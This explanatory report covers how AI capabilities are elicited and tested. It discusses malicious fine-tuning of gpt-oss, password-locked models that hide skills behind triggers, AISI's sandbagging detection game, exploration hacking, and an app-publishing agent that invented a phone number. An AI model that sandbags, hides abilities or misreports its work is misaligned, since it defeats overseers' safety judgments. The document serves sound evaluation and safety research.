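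OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either subject. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. They also point out that comparing each release only with existing models could let a series of open releases reach a dangerous level in small steps.

### The stand-in attacker

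OpenAI's safety claim depends on a substitution. A capable stand-in with a stated budget tried to push the model past the threshold and failed, so real attackers will probably fail too. The difficulty is that a best-elicited score is only a lower bound on maximal performance, and this argument treats it as close to an upper bound. That is reasonable if four conditions hold:

- The stand-in has at least as much skill, money and data as the attackers it represents.
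- It has searched well enough to come close to the best result its budget allows.
- A model that fails the tests would also fail to help with a real attack.
- Methods available to attackers will not improve much after the test.

OpenAI's case is strongest on skill and money, at least for lone attackers and small groups. But the budget limit rules out less than it seems to. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors, or about $4 million at an assumed two dollars an hour. That is already a seven-figure sum, so the imagined attacker is mainly held back from training a rival from scratch by a lack of expertise and data.

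Some evidence suggests that the search was thorough. In cybersecurity, the team tried several other methods, and none added more than four points. On the multiple-choice biology test, having many copies of the model vote on each answer did not help. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that their harnesses were simple, and that an attacker might gain by restoring the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They have indirect evidence on the last point, since OpenAI's o4-mini had trained on about twice as much biology text yet did no better than gpt-oss on biology tests once both had stopped refusing. Restoring the texts might therefore help an attacker little, but the same evidence suggests that the filtering had provided little protection.

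OpenAI asked outsiders to review its method. It later explained that it wanted them to review the fine-tuning rather than repeat it because it used so many resources. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR contributed 17 of the 22, and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of METR's six most urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth (METR, 2025).

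The sixth concerned the threshold for calling a model High. METR had asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them. Readers can therefore see that the fine-tuned model generally scored below o3, but not how far either was from High.

OpenAI also limited the review to proposals that it could carry out within 14 business days, and had the right to approve METR's post. It asked METR to delete a comparison with an earlier draft of the paper, and METR says the deletion did not change its conclusions. METR was not asked to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. It gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate research and then publishes the new weights. A person with no money or training could then use the retrained model, so with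 open weights the relevant budget B may belong to somebody other than the attacker.

### Attackers with years to work

For an open model, the hardest condition to defend is that methods stay the same. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use untrustworthy AI systems safely, explains in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* when a test by a stand-in for the attacker can support a safety claim. It imagines a red team (people hired to play the attacker) of 100 full-time contractors. This team probably outnumbers the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists, and its members are more skilled. If the model and its surroundings stay fixed, the developer can compare the labour and skill on each side.

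Better training methods and harnesses may make an open model much more dangerous than it was at release, and Redwood doubts that a developer can find a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community. The developer can forecast the improvement or repeat the test whenever methods improve. Repeating the test works while the model is only on the developer's servers, because the developer can restrict it after a bad result. OpenAI could repeat the test on gpt-oss, but it could not recall the weights if its claim had become false.

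The table allows a crude forecast. On TroubleshootingBench, the fine-tuned model scored 10.7 points below the expert score, a gap about four times what the extra training had gained. On ProtocolQA, the gap was 25.8 points, about 15 times the gain. Small improvements in method would not close these gaps. Larger improvements are possible, since OpenAI later nearly tripled Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two memory settings. But gpt-oss's failures on protocols look more like missing knowledge than lost memory.

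OpenAI has a better answer to the objection about time. Open models improve quickly, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the advanced ones only several months behind the best closed models, so an attacker in 2028 would have little reason to retrain a model from 2025. This makes the claim about gpt-oss more believable, because one model adds less danger as better ones appear. This answer doesn't limit the danger from open models as a group, and every later developer has to make the argument again with a stronger model.

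### Tests that can still show inability

The stand-in argument also needs tests that a dangerous model would pass and a harmless one would fail. Several of the tests available to OpenAI in 2025 could no longer distinguish the two. On the long biology questions, all the helpful-only models and the open rivals scored far above the expert baseline. On the multiple-choice test, every model beat the 63% score marking the top fifth of individual experts, though all scored below the 80% achieved by pooling the experts' answers. OpenAI had stopped reporting results on high-school capture-the-flag exercises because they were too easy to be informative about risk.

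According to METR, o3 had passed the expert baseline on three of four earlier biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. The judgment that o3 was below High therefore seemed to depend heavily on ProtocolQA's 108 questions about faulty protocols. One outside recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap.

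OpenAI also built a replacement benchmark, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates wrote out procedures that they had used themselves and that could not be found online, then introduced errors and described the failed results. OpenAI kept 52 protocols from more than 100 submissions, and 12 other experts took the test to set the human score of 36.4%. If a later model exceeds that score, a new benchmark will be needed.

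Passing such a test is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, because most of the questions are harmless stand-ins for steps in a real attack. But a developer whose model passes every such test can no longer cite the results as evidence of safety, so it must either treat the model as dangerous or find another kind of argument that it is safe. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology as a precaution.

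The same shortage affects tests of long software projects, as METR's trouble with Sol showed, and replacing those tests is expensive. Timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of their work.

### Elicitation for closed models

For a closed model, the attacker is someone with an account who may trick the model into answering or split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. Developers can imitate this attacker with a helpful-only version of the model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent and Wallace and colleagues did with o3 in their biology tests. For their cybersecurity tests, Wallace and colleagues used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

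According to Redwood's post, before relying on prompting a helpful-only model, a developer must list the reasons the model might do worse in the test than it could, and argue that helpful-only training removes them. An aversion to harmful tasks is manageable, because it would appear throughout the training and be corrected. A habit of copying how a person would do the task is harder to deal with, since a model may have better strategies that no person would use. Deliberate sandbagging on a few important tests is harder still, because the training might never affect it.

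The gpt-oss results give a rough idea of what helpful-only training alone can miss. By Papernotes' figures, web browsing and biology training added nine points to the helpful-only model's score on each of two tests, the long questions and the multiple-choice test. Much of that gain came from browsing, which a closed-model developer can switch on without extra training.

By early 2026, better elicitation could no longer settle every question about closed models. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out a higher danger level for its earlier models. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and they said no. Their answer may be well informed, since they work with the model every day, but they also work for the company that sells it. Outsiders cannot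 repeat the survey with a bigger budget.

### Open models after gpt-oss

Other developers have been slow to follow OpenAI's example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (August 2026) says gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model its authors know of whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning tests before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) recommends requiring such tests before any open release. It also asks developers to consider every variant others might make of a model, including versions merged with other models or compressed to run on cheaper machines.

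Nobody has settled how to estimate a model's worst case rigorously, and the Singapore Consensus lists it among the open research problems. Even a standard fine-tuning attack requires choosing an algorithm and how long and how fast to train, and a poor choice can make a capable model look safe.

Open-weight models have since improved. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes the non-profit SaferAI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks, and it refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it received. An attacker who downloads it can skip the first stage of OpenAI's procedure for tasks like these.

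## Password-locked models as a test of elicitation

OpenAI could show that fine-tuning had raised gpt-oss's scores, but not how much ability the fine-tuning had missed. Every evaluator who reports a best-elicited score has this problem, because the model's maximum is unknown. To check an elicitation method, evaluators need a model whose ability they already know, just as an engineer can check a thermometer in melting ice, which is known to be at 0°C.

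In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password.

### Hiding an ability on purpose

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt leads it to exhibit the capability. A reasonable prompt does not supply the ability itself. For translating French words, an instruction to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt containing a French-English dictionary is not. If a reasonable prompt would elicit the capability but the evaluator does not know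 that prompt, the capability is hidden from the evaluator.

To hide a capability, the researchers collected answers from a strong model and a weak one. They then trained a third model, which started from the same weights as the strong one, on two kinds of example:

problem → weak model's answer

password + problem + password → strong model's answer

The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Of the prompts paired with weak answers, 80% contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish is quite stabby", presumably so that the model would respond only to the right one.

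The score with the password gives researchers a known target for elicitation. Suppose a locked model solves 10% of problems without the password and 60% with it. An elicitation method that reaches 50% without the password has recovered four-fifths of the hidden performance.

### What one demonstration recovered

The main experiments covered four tasks and used strong models with about seven billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned each locked model on *demonstrations*, which are problems paired with good answers. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations for programming and maths.

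| Task | Problems | Strong model | Weak model | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | Deepseek 7B Coder | Pythia 1B | Often one |
| Maths | 12,500 | Deepseek 7B Math | Pythia 1B | Often one |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | Deepseek 7B Coder | Pythia 1B | A few, but the score stayed below the password level |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | A few hundred |

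On tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. MMLU probably needed more demonstrations because each answer is a single letter, which contains little information and is easy to memorise.

Fine-tuning never reached the password level on the task of explaining errors in code. Greenblatt and colleagues think this was because of the demonstrations. The strong model had learned through reinforcement learning to write better explanations than the reference ones, so training on the reference explanations recovered only part of the performance. The score came very close to the password level when the researchers used the strong model's own explanations instead, but an evaluator testing an unfamiliar model would not have such demonstrations.

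Poor demonstrations set a similar limit. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a less accurate model, ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their scores with the password, however many demonstrations they had. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model, and Greenblatt and colleagues say this result weakens the conclusions of such tests.

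One result suggests that the locks were fragile. Training the locked model on the weak model's own answers slightly raised its accuracy on two of the four tasks, although those answers could hardly have taught it anything. The effect was small compared with that of good demonstrations, but the models may have been easy to unlock partly because of how the researchers locked them.

### Transfer between subjects and passwords

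Evaluators rarely have demonstrations for every dangerous task, so Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 512 demonstrations from one subject and tested them on others. Training on one branch of maths, or on one level of difficulty, unlocked the others about as well as training on all of them. Programming demonstrations also helped unlock maths in a model locked on both. Transfer between MMLU subjects was usually good but varied.

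Training on one subject transferred to others even when each subject had its own password. The researchers suggest that models represent the general difference between right and wrong answers more prominently than the difference specific to biology, so training on biology also affects other subjects. But the models with several passwords were less well locked to begin with, especially when the passwords separated levels of difficulty in maths, and this may explain part of the transfer.

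### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

Good demonstrations may not exist for tasks that people do badly, but evaluators may still recognise a correct answer, which is all that reinforcement learning requires. In a method called *expert iteration*, the locked model answered 640 problems, and the researchers kept the best 64 answers, trained the model on them and repeated this for 50 rounds.

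Suppose 1% of the model's answers are correct at first. The first round of 640 answers then contains about six correct ones, which make up about 10% of the 64 kept for training. If the model learned to match that mixture exactly, about 64 of its next 640 answers would be correct, enough to fill the next training batch. But if only one answer in 100,000 is correct, a round has less than a 1% chance of containing any, so training will almost always have no correct answers to reinforce.

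In the experiments, reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors. It worked much less well in maths, because the locked model was imitating Pythia 1B, which is very poor at maths, and so rarely produced good solutions during training. It failed on models that had learned to produce random text when the password was missing. Training first on a few demonstrations of middling quality often brought high accuracy in fewer steps.

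The result also depends on the evaluator's skill. Greenblatt and colleagues had trouble getting PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to work at all. An evaluator who had tried only that method might have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

### How realistic the locks were

Fine-tuning often makes superficial changes that more fine-tuning can undo, so a lock added by fine-tuning might be unusually easy to remove. To test this, the researchers trained small models, with 18 million weights, to apply sequences of simple functions to strings of digits. Without the password, the models skipped half of the 32 functions. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, but still only a small number of demonstrations.

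Greenblatt and colleagues give other reasons for caution. The weak models were trained to imitate the strong ones, which gave reinforcement learning some correct answers to build on. The strong models had received extra training on the tasks, so the hidden ability may have been easier to elicit than a naturally hidden one. They therefore expect their results to be less informative about ordinary under-elicitation, where nobody hid the ability and the right answers may be less prominent in the model. The method also doesn't measure gains from tools or better harnesses.

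### AISI's games of hide and seek

Other researchers, including Hofstätter and colleagues in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), have since used password-locked models to test more methods. Taylor, Black and colleagues, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), cite that study as further evidence that a few demonstrations can unlock such models, and as a case in which *anti-refusal training*, which teaches a model to answer harmful requests, recovered hidden performance.

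Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, asked the harder question of whether evaluators could tell a sandbagging model from one that was simply weaker. In their final game, a red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of similar size had to identify which ones were sandbagging.

The red team made two sandbagging models from Llama 3.3 70B by training it to imitate the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. One, Cedar, underperformed on many tasks unless a string of meaningless symbols came before the task. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises that used tools. Its "password" was a two-space indent in the tool descriptions, instead of the usual four.

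Three models were harmless, but two had odd behaviors meant to mislead the blue team. Baobab overused double negatives and Maple sometimes switched languages. Yew was Llama 3.1 8B padded with layers that did nothing, so that it looked bigger.

The blue team first spent 160 working hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 hours during which it could also fine-tune the models. The table gives the probability it assigned to each model being a sandbagger.

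| Model | Truth | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, a worse result than guessing would have produced. After the first phase it wrote, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The team probably exaggerated its confidence because the rules rewarded extreme probabilities.

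Cedar was hard to catch because it had learned to match the weaker model's probabilities for each word, so it made the weaker model's natural mistakes. The blue team tried worked examples and 16 other prompts, some of them Bible verses, but these did not help, and the harmless models often improved as much as the sandbaggers. *Probes*, which are meant to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity, did point to Cedar, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to change its verdict.

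Training on a single demonstration was much more effective. For each task, the team repeatedly trained the model on a correct solution by Claude Opus, a stronger model, to a question the model had struggled with. Cedar's scores rose above their password level on every task tested. The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak's hacking exercises, but in a later test Oak's score on them rose by about 35 points.

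Fine-tuning therefore removed the sandbagging in both models but did not prove which models had been sandbagging. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of science questions, and so did the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B on some reasoning tasks. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune on the test task to remove possible sandbagging, because detecting it is harder.

Two findings from earlier studies did not fully hold for these models. Training Cedar on science questions raised its score by 17 points on hacking and 41 points on tic-tac-toe, similar to the transfer Greenblatt and colleagues had seen. But training Oak on other tasks barely raised its hacking score, so the blue team became less suspicious of Oak. Anti-refusal training also failed, cutting refusals almost to zero but lowering scores on most tasks. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier studies had often used anti-refusal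 examples much closer to the test tasks.

The game had one blue team and two sandbaggers made from the same original model, so it cannot give an error rate for any of these methods.

### The premises behind prompting

Redwood Research, where Greenblatt and Roger worked, has also described what a developer must assume to treat an elicited score as close to the true maximum. When eliciting by prompting, the developer assumes that helpful-only training has removed most causes of underperformance, and must then argue that the remaining causes, mainly targeted sandbagging, are unlikely.

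Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence for that last step. The model may be unable to work out that underperforming would serve any goal. Its scores may fit the trend set by earlier models. Or it may do worse on hard questions than on easy ones, as language models usually do, whereas a model that sandbags clumsily might fail in an unusual pattern.

All three can fail. Redwood thought models at the time could barely do the necessary reasoning, but Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can already recognise tests and imitate weaker systems. Performance trends are often irregular even when no model is sandbagging. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because they came from a real weaker model, although the red team, not Cedar, designed the imitation.

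According to Redwood Research, a sandbagging model that underperforms on only a few tasks may stand out, while one that underperforms on many is likely to lose the habit through ordinary training. Cedar and Oak roughly fit this description. Training on almost any one task raised Cedar's scores on the others, while Oak's narrow underperformance survived such training but looked suspicious to the blue team from the start.

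### The premises behind fine-tuning

If the developer cannot rule out sandbagging, it can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. Redwood Research's argument for this assumes that a model that would underperform on the test tasks would also underperform on the training tasks, that the training signal penalises underperformance, and that training removes the behaviour it penalises.

If there are few tasks, the training set might not include any on which the model underperforms. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly puts five in the training set and five in the test set. If the model sandbags on only one task, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set, so the model is never trained on it. If it sandbags on two, there is a 22% chance that both are in the test set.

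Developers sometimes train a model on tasks that differ from the test tasks to avoid teaching it the test, but this makes it easier for a model to sandbag selectively. A model might also notice that it did not write a demonstration, cooperate while copying it, and underperform again when producing its own text. One remedy is to insert human-written passages at irregular points in the model's own text, so that the model cannot predict which words will come from a person.

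Training stops penalising underperformance when a model is better than the people who teach or grade it. Suppose experts solve 60% of a problem set and the model could solve 80%. Training it to copy the experts would reward it for performing at about their level, and the evaluator might record 60% as its maximum. The Llama 7B experiment was a small version of this, since the locked models could give better answers than their teacher but often scored far below what they reached with the password.

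People can delay the problem by spending more effort, for example by having an expert take a week to write or grade an answer that a model produces in five minutes. But a model that is worse than experts overall may still be better at something specific, such as identifying who runs an anonymous account from the style of its posts.

A model's best strategy may also differ from a person's. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, AI agents called the scoring program about eight times as often as people did. Training them to work as people do might lower their scores. Reinforcement learning can find a model's best strategy without human examples, but only if the evaluator can recognise good results and the model tries that strategy often enough.

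Training may also fail to remove underperformance that it does penalise. Expert demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may not be enough. Designers may be unable to directly train a model's ability to learn from experience during a month-long task, so they could not train away sandbagging on that skill either. In reinforcement learning, a model could avoid good strategies so consistently that there is never one to reward, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. People can counter this by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does. Redwood also considers whether a very capable model could interfere with training from the inside, but doubts that this would work.

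Experiments with password-locked models test some of these premises, but they only show whether a method can recover performance that researchers can already produce. Nobody can lock away a superhuman ability that they do not yet know how to bring out. The locked models also all underperform by design, and Redwood Research would find the evidence more convincing if elicitation also worked on models that underperformed for several different reasons.

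### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach one?

When fine-tuning unlocks a password-locked model, the researchers know the ability was already there, since they hid it themselves. With an ordinary model, a higher score after fine-tuning might come from a new skill. Tic-tac-toe in AISI's game is a clear example, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could learn from one winning game a sequence of moves that would win every time. Most models' scores rose to nearly 100%, including those of harmless models.

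Oak's result is harder to interpret. Its password raised its hacking score by 13 points, but one demonstration raised it by about 35. The demonstration may have taught Oak something new, or it may have brought out an ability that the password did not. Some of the difference may also be luck, since the team tested several stages of training and kept the one with the highest score.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something if, under some set of conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Trying in this sense requires no intentions. A model tries to do a task if aiming at that task is the best explanation of its output.

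They suggest a check for arithmetic. If a model answers 57 to 23 + 34, the tester changes 23 to 24 to see whether the answer changes, and also rewords the question to see whether the answer stays the same. A model told to output 57 whatever the question would fail the first check. Evaluators should discard outputs that are not attempts at the task and look for the conditions under which the remaining ones succeed most reliably.

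On this account, gpt-oss's 0% on long biology questions is not evidence of inability, because the model refused to answer. The same account supports METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol that excludes cheating runs, since stealing an answer is not an attempt at the work. But Harding and Sharadin warn that a result becomes less reliable when few outputs remain, as happened on METR's long tasks.

Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model because they think fine-tuning differs from ordinary training only in degree. On this view, a score after fine-tuning strictly measures the new model's ability. But if the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with the original training, they count its success as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They suggest that the amount of computation could measure how hard an ability is to elicit.

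This criterion works well for Greenblatt and colleagues' programming task. One solved problem cannot teach the general skill of programming, so a model that solves many new problems after seeing it must have had most of the skill already. The criterion works badly for tic-tac-toe, where just as little training taught the model a new skill. An evaluator therefore also has to ask how much a demonstration could have taught. They could check this by giving the same demonstration to a model known to lack the ability and seeing how much it improves.

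Some philosophers object to the account, arguing that language models are not agents and do not really do anything, so it makes no sense to ask what they would do if they tried. Harding and Sharadin take no position on whether models are agents, but point out that people ascribe abilities to many things that aren't agents, as when they say that warmer air can hold more moisture.

A harder objection comes from older debates about human ability. Someone might be able to dance but become so nervous when trying that they only flail. For models, Harding and Sharadin imagine safety training so effective that no prompt ever leads a model to produce hate speech. Perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried, but it seems natural to say that the training removed the ability. They suggest also requiring that some action that would lead to success is practically available to the model, where availability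 depends on how likely the model is to take that action. A hidden ability then becomes less available as the model becomes less likely to show it, with no obvious point at which it disappears.

Recent AI papers define capability differently. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a model as capable only if its average result across many similar questions and prompts stays above a baseline, which is closer to typical than to maximal performance. It calls an ability *latent* if prompting or *steering* (altering a model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and *absent* if the model needs further training. By that rule, an ability that only fine-tuning can bring out is absent, even if it takes very little training.

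*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them within a computing budget. The model has practically no chance of solving some tasks, solves others reliably, and falls somewhere in between on the rest. On this view, fine-tuning that raises a model's success rate from 5% to 90% makes an existing ability more reliable, while a rise from almost zero looks more like teaching a new one.

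Whether fine-tuning reveals a skill or teaches it matters less for an open-weight model, because an attacker who can fine-tune the model can use the skill either way. If customers can only prompt a model, its score after fine-tuning may include skills that none of them can reach. If Oak were such a model, its customers could not have obtained the 35-point gain from fine-tuning, but they would have gained 13 points by indenting the tool descriptions by two spaces.

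## Best-case tests with human help and large budgets

Researchers who hide a model's ability behind a password know how well the model can perform, but nobody knows whether an AI system can complete a task that none has completed before. One way to find out is to make conditions as favourable as possible and see whether the system succeeds. Two projects did this in 2026. One let people help an AI agent past obstacles, and the other gave one model many extra attempts, which brought total spending to about eleven times the reported cost of the official test.

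### An agent publishes an iPhone app

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports the first experiment of CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a research collaboration led from Princeton University. The team asked an agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a harness for long tasks, to build a simple app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the publishing process, which requires a developer to obtain signing certificates, host a privacy policy on a public web page, fill in Apple's questionnaires and deal with its reviewers.

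The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later.

People stepped in five times. The team attributes four of these to Apple's rules or to faulty infrastructure. For example, Apple blocks simulated mouse clicks on sensitive dialogs such as two-factor login, and OpenClaw crashed once and needed a restart. The fifth counted against the agent because it could not find login details the team had given it earlier.

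The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for one, and the team discovered this only later, in the logs. In the essay version of their paper, Kapoor and colleagues count two errors, one of which needed human help. The paper's abstract mentions only the "single avoidable manual intervention", which is accurate but leaves out the made-up phone number. The published app also has a sound switch that does nothing.

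The run cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost $25, and nearly all the rest paid for checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. OpenClaw normally checks every 30 minutes, which would have cut the cost of waiting from about $975 to about $160 if each check cost the same. Partway through, the agent reduced the running cost from $35 an hour to $3 by delegating the checks to subagents and keeping shorter notes.

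Setting up the agent took another $50 and about eight hours of work. A spammer would need to do this only once, and a single check could presumably cover many apps in the queue, so each further app would cost closer to $25 than to $1,000. The team warned Apple four weeks before publishing.

### Which kinds of help are fair

Kapoor and colleagues call this type of test an *open-world evaluation*. It consists of one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting, where people may help the agent and researchers judge the result mainly by reading the agent's logs. They propose it as a complement to benchmarks. A benchmark may overstate ability because a task precise enough to mark automatically is also precise enough to train for. It may also understate ability if an agent that could do the work gets stuck on a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots.

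They mainly argue that average performance and the upper bound of performance are different quantities and need different tests. Measuring an average requires many tasks, and few evaluators can afford hundreds of runs at $1,000 each, let alone at the roughly $20,000 Anthropic spent having Claude agents write a C compiler. But a government or an app store that wants early warning needs to know what agents can do under favourable conditions, because those abilities may soon be widespread. A few runs can show this, and a person can solve the CAPTCHAs in them by hand. Helping the agent past an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test improves the measurement. METR applies similar reasoning when it removes spurious failures.

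Deciding which obstacles are incidental is hard, and the answer depends on the claim being tested. Apple's two-factor dialog is incidental to whether an agent can handle the paperwork of publishing an app, but it matters a great deal to whether spammers could submit thousands of apps without human labour, because Apple designed the dialog to stop software from approving it. A spammer would still need a person for that step, though perhaps only once per account.

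Help can also supply the ability itself. The essay describes an experiment by Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators, who asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed, producing solutions that only gamed the goal. With human guidance, one of them, Claude Code, succeeded. That result measures a person and an agent working together, and how much of the success is due to the agent depends on what the person told it. Greenblatt and colleagues set a similar limit on prompts, ruling out any that supply the ability themselves.

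The budget B in maximal(M, B) therefore has to cover human help as well as money and time. It has to state who may step in, for which obstacles and how often. Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording every intervention and the reason for it. They acknowledge that blaming the OpenClaw crash on infrastructure was a judgment call.

### What one run can support

Kapoor and colleagues admit that these evaluations typically have a sample of one, follow no common standard and are hard to reproduce. The results cannot be used to rank models, because one agent's results may vary more between runs than two agents' results differ from each other. They also say that a single success may reveal little about a typical attempt. In the CRUX run, Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the run did not show how the agent would have handled a rejection.

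A short calculation shows how weak the evidence is. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, it has a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding on its only attempt. By the usual 95% standard, one success in one attempt therefore rules out only success rates below 5%. For n successes in n attempts, the lowest rate that remains plausible is

lowest plausible rate = 0.05^(1/n)

which gives 22% for two successes out of two and 74% for ten out of ten.

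Even this assumes that the evaluators would have published a failure. If twenty teams each try a task on which agents succeed 5% of the time, the chance that at least one team has a success to announce is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

The CRUX team told the agent that it was being evaluated, reasoning that a success demonstrates the ability whether or not the agent knows about the test. That argument holds only for successes, since an agent that knows about a test could fail it on purpose. Telling the agent may also have affected how it worked. The team had told it that unnecessary requests for help would be counted, which may be why it invented a phone number.

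### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved questions, and AI companies have used them to show what their models can do. The mathematician Terence Tao objected to this kind of evidence because "Successes are announced and failures are not." *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, responds with a benchmark that fixes the problems and the budget in advance. Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, and Thomas Bloom maintains the main website on Erdős problems. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, looking for those whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

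A model has to prove or disprove each of 68 conjectures in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours, no internet access and no human help. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, a score of 3%. It disproved problem 74 for $218 and proved problem 126 for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

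A billing workaround shows how much the score depends on the budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness charged the model at Sol's rates, which were about half as high. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had cost between $545 and $572. The extra money let Astra disprove a third conjecture, problem 1, for $405. The problem dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded this solution from the official score because it exceeded the $300 limit.

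The same run therefore gives two solutions with a $300 cap and three with a $500 cap. With a $200 cap it would have given none if Astra had worked the same way, but Astra might have worked differently because it could see its remaining budget and paced itself accordingly. The budget display was also wrong, showing about $140 remaining when Astra had already spent $300 at actual prices.

### The cost of each solved problem

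Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varied setups. Across all attempts, the model solved five of the 68 problems at least once.

| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so none of them could have counted officially.

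The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600, roughly 2% of the more than $220,000 that Epoch AI spent on all attempts. Most of the money went on failures, including 172 attempts at 56 problems that Astra never solved. Astra's cheapest success cost $47, but that figure badly understates what someone should expect to pay for a solution to an open Erdős problem.

| What is counted | Spending | Problems solved | Cost per problem solved |
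|---|---|---|---|
| Official score with the $300 cap | about $20,000 | 2 | about $10,000 |
| The official run at its actual cost | about $37,000 | 3 | about $12,000 |
| All attempts | over $220,000 | 5 | over $44,000 |

Adamczewski and Bloom give the $20,000 and the $10,000, which match 68 attempts at about $300 each. The second row is an estimate based on 65 failed attempts at $545 to $572 each, plus the three solutions. On these figures, the attempts after the official run cost at least $180,000 and added two problems, at more than $90,000 each. Some of that money paid for solving the same problems again to see how much results varied, but returns still fell as spending rose.

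Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that the extra attempts do not count towards Astra's score. The 3% figure is for comparing models, because every model worked under the same limits. The five solved problems are a better guide to what Astra can do, but still only a lower bound for a budget of this size. At the one-in-three success rate seen on problems like 548 and 571, three independent attempts would all fail 30% of the time (0.67³).

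Requiring Lean proofs may also hide some mathematical ability. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem, the proof in ordinary language ran to 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly to derive a known result that Lean's library lacked. CRUX's approach might have allowed a person to help with that part. Epoch AI treats it as part of the task, which makes the result easier to verify but may make the score too low.

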